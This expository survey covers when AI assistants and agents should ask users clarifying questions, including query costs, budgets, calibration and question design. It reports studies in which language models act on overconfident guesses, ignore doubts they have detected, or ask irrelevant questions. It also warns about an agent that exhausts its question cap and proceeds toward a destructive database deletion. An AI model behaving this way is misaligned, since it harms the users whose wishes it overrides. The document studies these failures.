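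Tang and colleagues found facts like this in their planning tasks. They measure how far the safest possible plan could fall short of the best result if the agent doesn't know a fact, as a fraction of that result. In a task about driving passengers with two vehicles, a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself, but once the agent knew everything else, not knowing the limit could lose it 14%. For the time at which one vehicle had to return, the possible loss was 35% by itself and under 1% once the agent knew the rest.

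*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013) explains that an exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of questions and answers. Ten yes-or-no questions can be asked in 3.6 million orders, even before counting the answers, so designers usually look only one step ahead.

A fix that needs less computation is to look further ahead, but only at repeated measurements of a single item. Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, studied the choice between several items whose quality a system can measure only imprecisely. In their example, one measurement is worth less than it costs, so a system that looks one step ahead stops immediately. But each further measurement adds more value than the last, up to the third, so a short series is worth its cost. Their "blinkered" method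 calculates, for each item, the value of measuring it once, twice, three times and so on. If any of those series is worth its cost, the system takes the first measurement and then calculates again.

In simulations with two items and up to five measurements, this improved the final result by as much as 0.30 out of a possible 0.5. It needs only modest extra computation, but it wouldn't help with the two colleagues because it never combines questions about different things.

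Looking further ahead doesn't always help. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) describes a simulated task with strong time pressure, in which an agent could order laboratory blood tests. The paper reports that letting the agent look one step further ahead made no difference at any of the settings tried, because after each test it was already time to stop.

The system can safely stop asking if every available question costs more than a perfect answer is worth. No series of answers can be worth more than one perfect answer, and every series costs at least as much as its least costly question. At a 98% belief, a perfect answer is worth 0.2, so the system can act without considering longer plans if every question costs more than that. If questions cost 0.01, the one-step rule might be stopping too soon.

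### Systems that are too sure what people want

All these calculations start from the system's belief about what the person wants, which may be wrong. Suppose a system is 98% confident that the person wants an action, but in cases like this it is right only 70% of the time. It will calculate that a perfect answer is worth 0.2, when it is actually worth 3. If answering makes the person worse off by 1, the system will act without asking and leave them worse off by 2 on average than if it had asked.

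Forcing the overconfident system to ask would not necessarily help. If the person's answers are right 80% of the time, a "no" lowers the system's belief only to 92%, so it goes ahead anyway. The person has spent time on an answer that doesn't change what the system does, although following it would have been worth 1.

Language models tend to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard tasks, while on the easiest ones the models were underconfident. A model could in principle work out the correct answers to the reasoning tasks, so the results may not carry over to guesses about what a particular user wants.

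Models are also overconfident when they act as agents. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models state their confidence in each step while they shopped online, did simulated household chores and used websites. GPT-5.1's confidence was higher than its success rate in every setting, with an average error between 24 and 66 percentage points. A single confidence score combines doubt about what the user meant with doubt caused by, for example, a confusing website, and only the first is a reason to ask the user.

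Matsnev had the models rate separately how complete each request was, and ask a question if they thought something was missing. Most models then made better decisions about when to ask. But GPT-5.1 still asked about only one in ten of the vague shopping requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of them. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5.1's questions were about requests that were already complete.

The closest evidence about users' wishes comes from Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. They used language models to help write conversations in which a user states a preference and later says something that casts doubt on it. For example, a user who likes savoury food mentions that they have been exploring local bakeries. Human judges chose a reply that still relied on the old preference only 8.5% of the time. They preferred one that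 asked, checked or offered options.

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, relied mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies to these uncertain cases, though many of those replies also included a question or some hedging. The models picked a suitable reply 82% of the time when choosing from four ready-made ones, but wrote a suitable reply themselves 37% of the time. When Dey and colleagues told them which approach to take, the models carried it out in 95% of cases.

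So the models can often detect that a preference is in doubt, but they usually reply without taking that into account. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a similar finding by Su and Cardie, whose models often identified an ambiguity when asked about it but otherwise answered as if it weren't there. A method like Dong's, which makes the model write down its probabilities and calculate from them, should help with this problem, but it can't help a model whose probabilities are wrong.

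More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason, it asked fewer questions. They suggest it used the extra effort to improve its answer to its own interpretation of the request.

Newer models still ask too little, at least in some tests. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave out some requirements. On tasks about finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

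Tang and colleagues also tested whether models ask the right questions. They paired each fact that could change the plan with one that sounded just as important but made no difference. For example, the best routes might depend on one vehicle's early return but not the other's. Leaving aside one model that hardly asked anything, four recent models learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant ones before making their first plan. In the largest tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked around 11 questions per task. These models could plan well when they had all the facts, so they might choose better questions if they first checked which missing facts would change the plan.

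Better training may help with overconfidence. Dey and colleagues found that changing the prompt didn't reliably fix the problem, but training the models on people's preferred responses narrowed the gap in how acceptable users found the replies. A designer can also correct the system's confidence figures from outside. If records show that a system is right only 70% of the time when it reports 98%, the designer can use 70% in the calculation, which brings the value of a perfect answer back up from 0.2 to 3. The records need to come from checked outcomes, because a user who doesn't complain may not have noticed the mistake.

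## How are per-query costs and budgets set?

A stopping rule works only if someone has put a number on the query cost, so that the system can weigh each query's cost against its benefit. A designer who doesn't want to choose that number can instead set a query budget, which is a fixed limit on how many queries the system may use, regardless of their benefit.

Suppose an assistant could ask ten questions in a day, and the answers are worth 9, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 to the user. If the assistant sees all ten at the start and has a budget of three questions, it asks the ones worth 9, 6 and 4. Any query cost between 3 and 4 gives the same result. A budget of two matches any cost between 4 and 6.

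The cost and the budget no longer match when questions come up one at a time during the work. Suppose the questions arrive with values 1, 0.5, 2, 9, 0, 6, 3, 0.2, 4, 1, in that order. With a cost of 3.5, the assistant still asks the questions worth 9, 6 and 4, for a total value of 19. With a budget of three, an assistant that asks whenever an answer has any value uses up its budget on the first three questions, for a total value of 3.5. Its average total over all possible orders is 8.9.

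But a per-query cost doesn't limit the number of queries. On a day with four times as many requests of each kind, the assistant with a cost of 3.5 asks twelve questions. A budget of three guarantees that the user never answers more than three.

An assistant can use its query budget better if it knows roughly what requests to expect. Suppose it has one query left, and each request is equally likely to have any of the ten values. If one more request is coming, the saved query will be worth 2.7 on average, so the assistant should use it now only for an answer worth more than that. It can calculate a threshold for every earlier request by working backwards from the last one.

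| Requests still to come | Use the last query only if the answer is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 9 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0 |

A daily budget can be expressed as a cost per query, which falls as the day goes on. Setting that cost requires information about how many requests are coming and how much they tend to be worth, which a new assistant does not have.

### Caps and costs in tests

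*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets on eight language models doing customer service for simulated users. It measured the burden on the user with an "attention cost", which counts each question and adds more for any that are hard to read or not worth asking.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Fall in task score (out of 100) | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
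|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Without a cap, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. A cap of three still removed a third of the burden, so much of it must have come from a minority of sessions with many questions.

Telling the models to ask sparingly saved only 16%. A third method, which allowed a question only if its estimated information gain exceeded a threshold, saved nothing. This result is weak evidence against query costs in general, because the method used information gain instead of the value of information.

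Models also respond badly when someone tells them the penalty for asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but consulting the expert incurred a penalty. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while its own answer earned at least 0. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of trials. Four of the models consulted the expert more often when the penalty rose from 0 to 0.1 points.

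When You and colleagues gave the models the accuracies and costs as bare numbers, the models chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, even though they could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers. In a separate task, an external rule that did the arithmetic earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The rule did about as well when it used each model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence in the particular question. These were fairly small models answering factual questions, so stronger assistants may handle a stated cost better. Still, both studies suggest that the surrounding software should enforce the limit, whether a cost or a cap.

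### Putting a number on a query

The simplest option is to assign every question the same cost, as Dong and colleagues did. They describe this as a reasonable first approximation. The best policy depends heavily on the cost chosen. With Gemini on the animal and disease tasks, the best of the simpler policies at a cost of 0.01 was to ask until the model was 90% confident, at 0.05 to ask five questions, and at 0.20 to ask none.

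A flat charge misses differences between questions. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of that came from the surcharge for needless questions, such as asking for something the user had already said. The number of words in the questions barely predicted which conversation was more tiring. (The annotators read the conversations and didn't have to answer anything themselves.)

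Cost can also be based on response time. *Beyond Labels* (2026) sets the cost of a query to the predicted number of seconds an annotator will need, using a formula fitted to crowd workers' times. Those times increased linearly with the number of words on the screen, and more steeply when people ranked the words than when they picked one.

The time people take to answer depends on the kind of question. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product took a median of 5 seconds per question. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports an average of about 57 seconds for a preference judgement. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds to say which of two long answers to a difficult query was better.

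| Query | Time | Price at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy clarifying question | 5 seconds | 2 cents |
| Preference judgement | 57 seconds | 24 cents |
| Comparison of two long answers | 419 seconds | $1.75 |

Response time leaves out the interruption and the stress, and it can also mislead in a more harmful way. People with approval fatigue answer quickly because they have stopped reading. A system that bases its costs on their response times will assign a lower cost to each prompt and send more of them, which is likely to make the fatigue worse.

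A cost that rises with the number of recent queries discourages a system from asking too often. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) studied a tool that helps people spend less time on certain websites and asks them how strict it should be. People were significantly more likely to keep using the tool if it asked on a quarter of their visits than if it asked on every visit. Answering took little time, so the burden seems to have come from the repetition.

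Suppose the first query of the day costs 1, the second 2, the third 3 and so on. If the assistant can see all ten requests at once, it asks the questions worth 9, 6 and 4, then stops because the next answer is worth 3 and would cost 4. A budget of three queries would give the same result. With the rising cost, however, the assistant can still ask if an eleventh request arrives with an answer worth 20. The designer also has to decide how fast the cost falls when the assistant stops asking for a while, and the website study doesn't help with that choice.

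Finally, users could set the cost themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant with a cost function that the user can configure. In one version, a question of up to 100 words has no cost. The cost then rises steadily and at 200 words reaches 1, the score for a perfect answer, so a question that long is never worth asking.

Few people know the attention cost of a question on a scale like this. They may find it easier to say how much worse a result they would accept to avoid a question. A clear and useful question has an attention cost of about one unit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points to the task score per unit. A user who would give up more than two points to avoid a unit is better off with the cap.

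### If the cost is wrong

Any of these methods could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Suppose the true cost of a query is 2.5 and the assistant receives the same ten requests.

| Cost the assistant uses | Queries asked | Value of the answers | True cost of asking | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 26.7 | 22.5 | 4.2 |
| 1.25 (half) | 5 | 24 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| 2.5 (correct) | 4 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
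| 5 (double) | 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Setting the cost at half its true level loses 4% of the net value, and setting it at double loses 17%. Ignoring the cost loses 65%, so a rough estimate is much better than none.

Setting the cost at half its true value makes the assistant ask some questions worth between half the true cost and the full cost, and each one loses at most half the true cost. Setting it at double makes the assistant skip questions worth between one and two times the true cost, and each skipped question loses up to the full true cost. Doubling loses more in this example, but halving could easily be worse for a system with hundreds of trivial questions and few important ones, because the assistant would ask many of the trivial ones.

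In both cases, the assistant still asks every question worth more than twice the true cost. Setting the cost wrong therefore affects whether the assistant asks borderline questions, but not the most important ones, unless the assistant is too overconfident to recognise them.

### Paying to see the reward

Some answers improve many later decisions, which makes them harder to weigh against a cost. Suppose an assistant writes a news briefing every morning. It knows style A is worth 5 to the user. Style B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 7. The assistant can find out which only by using B and asking for a rating, at a cost of 10.

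B is worth 4.5 on average, so trying it once loses 0.5. Half the time, the assistant learns that B is better and gains 2 on every later morning. With N mornings left, including today, the rating is worth N − 1.5 on average. That is 98.5 with 100 mornings left but only 9.5 with 11 left, which is less than the rating's cost.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward that it sees after each action. In the active version, the agent still earns the reward but doesn't see it unless it pays a query cost c. In the simplest case, the agent chooses among K options for n rounds and tries to minimise:

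Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option and Rₜ is the reward in round t. Qₜ is 1 if the agent pays to see that reward and 0 if it doesn't.

With noisy ratings, the value of the first one depends on how many more the agent will request and what they show. An exact calculation is impractical because it has to cover every combination of good and bad ratings for every option. If each rating is a simple like or dislike, the number of combinations for K options and n rounds grows roughly as n^(2K), which is 10^48 for six options and 10,000 rounds. Scoring the options separately doesn't work either, because the choice between two of them can depend on a third. Looking only one rating ahead makes the agent stop too early, as it did with the two colleagues' flight, but here this affects almost every query.

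Krueger and colleagues suggest that the agent estimate how many ratings in a row it would take to change its current favourite. The agent multiplies that number by c, the cost of one rating. It then takes the loss it expects from settling on its favourite for good and scales it by a constant that sets how readily it asks. It requests another rating only if the total cost is less than the scaled loss. For example, if each rating costs 2 and changing the favourite would take about eight ratings, the agent keeps asking while the scaled loss is above 16. In simulations, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at any single cost, but it performed more reliably across different costs.

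They also show that the best strategy is to request ratings at the beginning and then stop for good. If a rating isn't worth requesting in one round, it will be worth even less in the next, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left. This argument assumes that the rewards don't change over time. A user's taste in briefings might change, and the assistant would then need to ask for ratings again occasionally.

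### From a budget to a cost

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a simulated car starts without information about its passenger's preferred speed, lane or following distance. At each step, it calculates the value of information for pairs of actions, such as slowing down and overtaking on the right, looking only one question ahead. It asks about the pair with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold c.

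The threshold works like a query cost. Myers and colleagues set it by trying different values until the car asked about as many questions as they wanted, without trying to measure what a question costs the passenger. The cost is therefore set to fit a budget, but the car can still ask more questions on a difficult drive and fewer on an easy one.

They compared this car with one that asked when it was uncertain and one that asked at random. Each of the 22 people took five simulated drives with each of the three cars.

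| | Value above a threshold | High uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important points" (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the uncertain car's questions were repeats, because its uncertainty could stay high after an answer, whereas repeating a question that has just been answered has little value. On four of the five subjective ratings, though, people didn't rate the value-based car significantly higher than the uncertain one.

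Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, spread a fixed budget over training in a different way. Their simulated robot arm learns to pick up a cube and asks for help only when its performance has got worse or stopped improving for a set number of steps. After each query it must wait for a cooldown period. The designer adjusts the length of this period until the average query rate fits the budget.

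| When the robot asks | Success | Share of budget used | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

Asking for help at random worked as well as asking when progress stalled. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think this is because the task is simple, so help is useful at almost any moment. They argue that their method should do better on harder tasks and that it is easier on the operator because it asks at a steadier rate, but they tested neither claim.

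The experiment is also a poor test of rationing, because no method came close to using up the budget. The cost of 0.05 per query had little effect too, since always asking gave the highest return even after deducting that cost.

### Label budgets in training

A developer collecting comparisons to train a model usually has the candidates before paying anyone to judge them. This resembles the case where the assistant sees all ten requests at once, so a budget does little harm. Running out of labels also makes the model somewhat worse instead of letting a particular dangerous action through.

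Researchers mostly take the budget as given and work out how to spend it. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues calculate, before collecting any answers, how often to ask each question. They prove that an upper bound on the model's largest squared prediction error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) split a fixed budget between correct answers written by people and cheaper comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the developer can also choose which annotator judges each comparison.

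The 1/n result suggests a way to choose the budget itself. Suppose the harm from the model's errors is A/n and each label costs c. The total, A/n + cn, is lowest at:

n = √(A/c)

If labels become four times as expensive, the developer should buy half as many. Misjudging c by a factor of two in either direction raises the total by only 6%. The developer has to estimate A from a pilot, by training the model on a few different numbers of labels and seeing how fast it improves.

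Budgets in recent experiments range from hundreds of labels to hundreds of thousands. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 human labels to train a small classifier, which then labeled the rest of the data. This worked about as well as training directly on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) needed as little as a sixth of the usual data. A developer can use these savings to spend less or to train a better model on the same budget.

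*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that when training runs in several rounds, spending more of the budget in the early rounds works better. That fits the advice to buy ratings at the beginning. But the experiments used simulated judgements and treated every pair as equally expensive, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Because labeling times differ so much, a budget in hours or dollars makes more sense than one in labels. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 320 hours at 57 seconds each and over 2,300 hours at 419 seconds each.

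### When the budget runs out

An assistant that uses up its budget mid-task can act on its best guess, take the most cautious option, or pause until the person can answer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, it is 70% confident that the person wants an action worth 10.

To calculate the cost of waiting for an answer, an assistant needs the expected length of the wait and the cost per unit of time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns a cost to every period that an agent spends waiting. If the person is available in one period out of four, the average wait is four periods. At a cost of 0.5 per period, the average delay costs 2.

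| | An unwanted action costs 10 | An unwanted action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | 4 | −23 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then follow a correct answer | 5 | 5 |

If each period of waiting cost 1 instead of 0.5, pausing would be worth 3. The assistant should then act on its guess in the first case but still wait in the second. The delay costs more if other agents need the result.

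Pausing moves the question into the next day's budget but doesn't save the person any effort, since they still have to answer eventually. The cautious option also isn't always available, because although an agent can leave a file alone, a car in traffic has to act.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent that had reached its cap on questions continued without asking. That default is sensible when an agent is choosing a replacement shirt, but dangerous when a coding agent has used its three questions on a variable name, a date format and a folder, and then reaches a command that may delete the customer database.

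If the ten requests arrive in random order and the assistant spends its three queries on the first requests with any value, it has none left for the most important question two thirds of the time. That chance is the same whether the answer is worth 9 or 1,000, because the cap doesn't depend on the stakes. Saving the last query for an answer worth more than a set threshold reduces the risk, but the assistant still couldn't ask about a second emergency on the same day.

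Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the customer-service rules required, so an agent could still request those after reaching its cap. A coding agent could have a similar exemption for deletions, payments and other actions it can't undo. The software should decide which actions qualify, since an agent that misjudges the danger won't request the exemption. The list needs to be short, because if forty actions a day are exempt, a cap of three no longer limits how much the person has to answer, and they may start approving the dangerous ones without reading them.

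## Can a system learn as much from fewer or easier questions?

An assistant that asks a user three questions a day can learn a lot or almost nothing, depending on the questions. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to reach for a plate. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the possibilities if the owner could tell those speeds apart. Nobody can, so the owner has to guess and the robot learns nothing from the answer.

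A common method called volume removal tends to produce questions whose options are hard to tell apart, because it looks for questions where the system thinks every answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a different one.

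### Questions the person can answer confidently

Their robot chooses the query with the highest information gain instead. This equals a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer, given the preference)]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system already knew the person's preference, and it is high when the person finds the options hard to tell apart. The best question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but the person can give confidently.

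Suppose a traveller is equally likely to care mostly about price or mostly about time. The table compares three questions the assistant could ask, using invented probabilities.

| Options | Chance of picking the first, if price matters most | Same, if time matters most | H(answer) | H(answer), given the preference | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two $480 flights, at 9:00 and 9:05 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
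| $480 with a stop, or $620 direct | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| $480 direct, or $620 with a stop | 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first two questions the same score, since the assistant can't predict either answer. The third question is very easy, but the assistant learns nothing from it, so ease alone isn't a good basis for choosing questions either.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on 15 people who used a driving simulator and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and on 12 people who worked with a real robot. For each task, each person compared 30 pairs of movements, half from each method, in random order. In all three settings, people rated the information gain questions as easier and came across fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. The difference in the number of such pairs was statistically significant only in the simulations.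 When people saw what the simulated car and the tossing robot had learned from each set of answers, they preferred the behaviour based on information gain.

So people got better results from the same number of questions, and with less difficulty. But volume removal was a weak baseline. In separate tests with simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes when they could answer "about equal", an option that is easy to add to most comparisons.

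### Information per second

A person can be confident in an answer and still need several minutes to reach it. A system can account for this by dividing each question's information gain by the time it takes to answer, then asking the question with the highest ratio. This makes sense when the person has agreed to spend a fixed amount of time. If one question yields 0.5 bits in 5 seconds and another yields 1.2 bits in 20 seconds, a minute of the first kind provides up to 6 bits and a minute of the second up to 3.6. The system can't use the ratio to decide when to stop, though, because even the best question may not be worth the person's time.

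*Beyond Labels* applied this idea to teaching a system which words are positive and which are negative. In the simplest query, the person labels one word. In a selection query, the person picks the most positive (or most negative) of several words and labels it. In a ranking query, the person puts all the words in order and marks where the positive ones end. With four words, a label provides at most 1 bit of information, a selection 3 bits and a ranking 6.9 bits, since a ranking has 24 possible orders and five places to put the mark.

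To measure how long the queries take, the researchers had paid online participants answer 20 selection and 20 ranking queries each. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 83 participants for selection and 63 for ranking. With n words on the screen, a selection took about 4.0 + 0.63n seconds and a ranking about 4.4n − 0.3 seconds. They then simulated the learning, using crowd workers' scores for each word to generate the answers.

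The table shows how many queries the system needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last two columns show that number multiplied by the time per query, first counting only the answering time and then adding a minute for each interruption.

| Query | Seconds each | Queries needed | Answering time | With a minute lost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes | 23 hours |
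| Select from four and label | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| Rank four | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes | 4.1 hours |

Ranking cuts the number of queries by 85% but the answering time by only 42%, which makes it slightly slower overall than selection. A hired rater who answers one query after another would do about equally well with either. But if every query interrupts other work, ranking takes less than half as much time as selection, because the person stops far less often.

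The best number of words also depends on whether the goal is to learn more per query or per second. Choosing from ten words taught the system more per query than choosing from three, but less per second. For rankings, the estimated information per second kept rising up to ten words, the most the researchers considered. Selecting queries by estimated information per second reportedly cut the total time by more than 57% compared with labels alone.

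That saving depends on people ranking the tenth word as carefully as the first. The simulated annotators did, but a person takes about 44 seconds to rank ten words, and *Beyond Labels* acknowledges that fatigue could violate its assumptions. The time for a single label is also uncertain. It equals the average of the two formulas' results for one word, so it seems to be an extrapolation.

### When is a harder question worth it?

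*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) studies the choice between comparisons and a more demanding query called an indifference adjustment. In a comparison, an assistant might ask whether a traveller prefers a $480 flight with a stop or a $620 direct flight. If the traveller chooses the $480 flight, the assistant learns only that avoiding the stop is worth less than $140 to them. In an indifference adjustment, the assistant asks what price would make the direct flight exactly as attractive as the $480 one. If the traveller says $550, the assistant learns that avoiding the stop is worth $70 to them.

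QUIVER asks for an adjustment instead of a comparison when:

information from an adjustment / information from a comparison > cost of an adjustment / cost of a comparison

In an earlier experiment with 83 roofing professionals, adjustments took about 15% more time and effort than comparisons, so an adjustment was worth choosing if it provided at least 15% more information. Burnat reports that comparisons become the better choice when adjustments take about twice as much time and effort.

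Burnat's results don't support that figure well. In the test that varied the cost, comparisons made up 77% of the preference queries even when both forms cost the same, and 90% when an adjustment cost three times as much. If adjustments provided twice as much information, the rule should have chosen them nearly every time at equal cost. In another experiment on the same test problem, adjustments made up 62% of the queries. The point where one form becomes the better choice seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so a designer would need to measure it for each task.

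It is also unclear how much the switching helps. QUIVER divides its budget between asking about preferences and testing designs. On the hardest problem, its final choice fell short of the best possible design by an average of 2.82 points, compared with 3.77 for a version that asked nothing and 3.90 for one that used only comparisons. But Burnat ran each version only five times, and the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. All the decision-makers were simulated.

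In another test, Burnat penalized each adjustment more heavily than the last to imitate fatigue. With the steepest increase, QUIVER asked 70 preference queries instead of 159. The share that were adjustments fell only from 62% to 55%, so QUIVER mainly asked fewer questions rather than switching to other types. The simulated answers stayed equally accurate throughout, but Burnat notes that a tired person might also give worse ones.

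### Questions that go unanswered

People may also skip a demanding question. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) consider a survey that asks people which product they would choose from a list. A longer list can reveal more about their tastes, but more people may skip it. Their method therefore multiplies each question's information gain by the chance that somebody answers it.

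Suppose a list of seven products would yield 0.9 bits but only 40% of people would answer, while a list of three would yield 0.6 bits and 80% would answer. The long list is then worth 0.36 bits on average and the short one 0.48. The system estimates the chance of a reply from its own record with lists of each length:

(α + answered) / (α + β + asked)

Here α and β represent the designer's initial guess. If both are 1 and people have answered six of eight questions, the estimate is 70%.

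Fukuda and Inoue simulated surveys with seven products and 100 questions. Choosing questions by information gain alone led to a squared error 16% higher than choosing them at random. When the method also allowed for missing replies, the error was 9% to 10% lower than with random choice. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of questions, that reduction is about the same as adding ten randomly chosen questions to the 100.

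The method assumes that not answering reveals nothing about a person's preferences. This could bias a real survey if, for example, people in a hurry skip long lists and also prefer different products from other people. The method also leaves out the time and attention people spend on questions they don't answer. An engineer who gives up halfway through a long message from a coding agent has still lost their place in their own work.

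### Looking before asking

A system can often learn about a person's preferences without asking questions. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) studied robots that learn from comparisons and from demonstrations, in which a person shows what they want. They call demonstrations passive data because the robot doesn't choose what the person shows it. A demonstration gives a rough idea of many preferences at once, while a comparison provides at most 1 bit about a specific point.

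They argue that the robot should use passive data, such as demonstrations, before it asks questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a question can be better if the robot chooses it after seeing the demonstration. Suppose an assistant has one question left and doesn't know whether a traveller minds layovers or early departures. If it looks at the booking history first, it may find out about layovers there and can use its question to ask about early departures.

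Bıyık and colleagues present this as a theorem for any number of questions. The proof is sound for a single question. With several, a robot that looks only one question ahead could in principle choose a worse series after the demonstrations than it would have chosen before them, for the same reason that it never asks about the two colleagues' departure times. The advice still seems right as a general rule, and the paper reports that the method learned more efficiently than alternatives that used the data in a different order.

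Demonstrations take people's time too, since somebody has to steer the robot. An assistant with access to old bookings, calendars or messages can learn from them without taking any more of the user's time. Suppose it starts with a 50% belief that a traveller would pay extra to avoid a layover. Travellers who would do so choose the direct flight 80% of the time, and the rest choose it 20% of the time. Three bookings in which this traveller paid more for a direct flight then count as much as three matching answers that are each right 80% of the time, and raise the belief to about 98%. In the earlier example, where the belief was also 98%, asking a question with an 80% reliable answer had no value.

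However, the assistant has to know what else the traveller could have chosen. It learns nothing about layovers from a direct flight if every flight that day was direct, and little about price if an employer paid. If the same employer paid for all three trips, the bookings are not independent evidence, so 98% is too high.

People's actions can also differ from what they want a machine to do. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they do. A car that only copied its owner would be too aggressive for its owner's taste. It could learn the owner's preference by asking them to compare two ways of overtaking.

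### When the answer comes too late

An assistant that explores for too long before asking a question may have already done much of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much this delay matters for agents on long tasks. They used 84 tasks whose instructions left out important information about the goal (what to produce), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context.

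The agents couldn't ask for the missing information. Instead, the researchers sent it in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took. They compared these runs with ones where the agent had full instructions from the start and ones where it never got the information. They did more than 6,000 runs in total, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

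The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas is a set of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro is a set of code repairs.

| Missing information | Known from the start | After 10% | After 50% | After 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
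| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On the tool tasks, learning the goal early nearly doubled the agent's success rate, but learning it halfway through hardly helped. Information about the input lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute this difference to how many later actions depend on each kind of information. An agent that misunderstands the goal may do everything wrong, while one with the wrong data may have to redo only some steps and can sometimes find the right data by itself.

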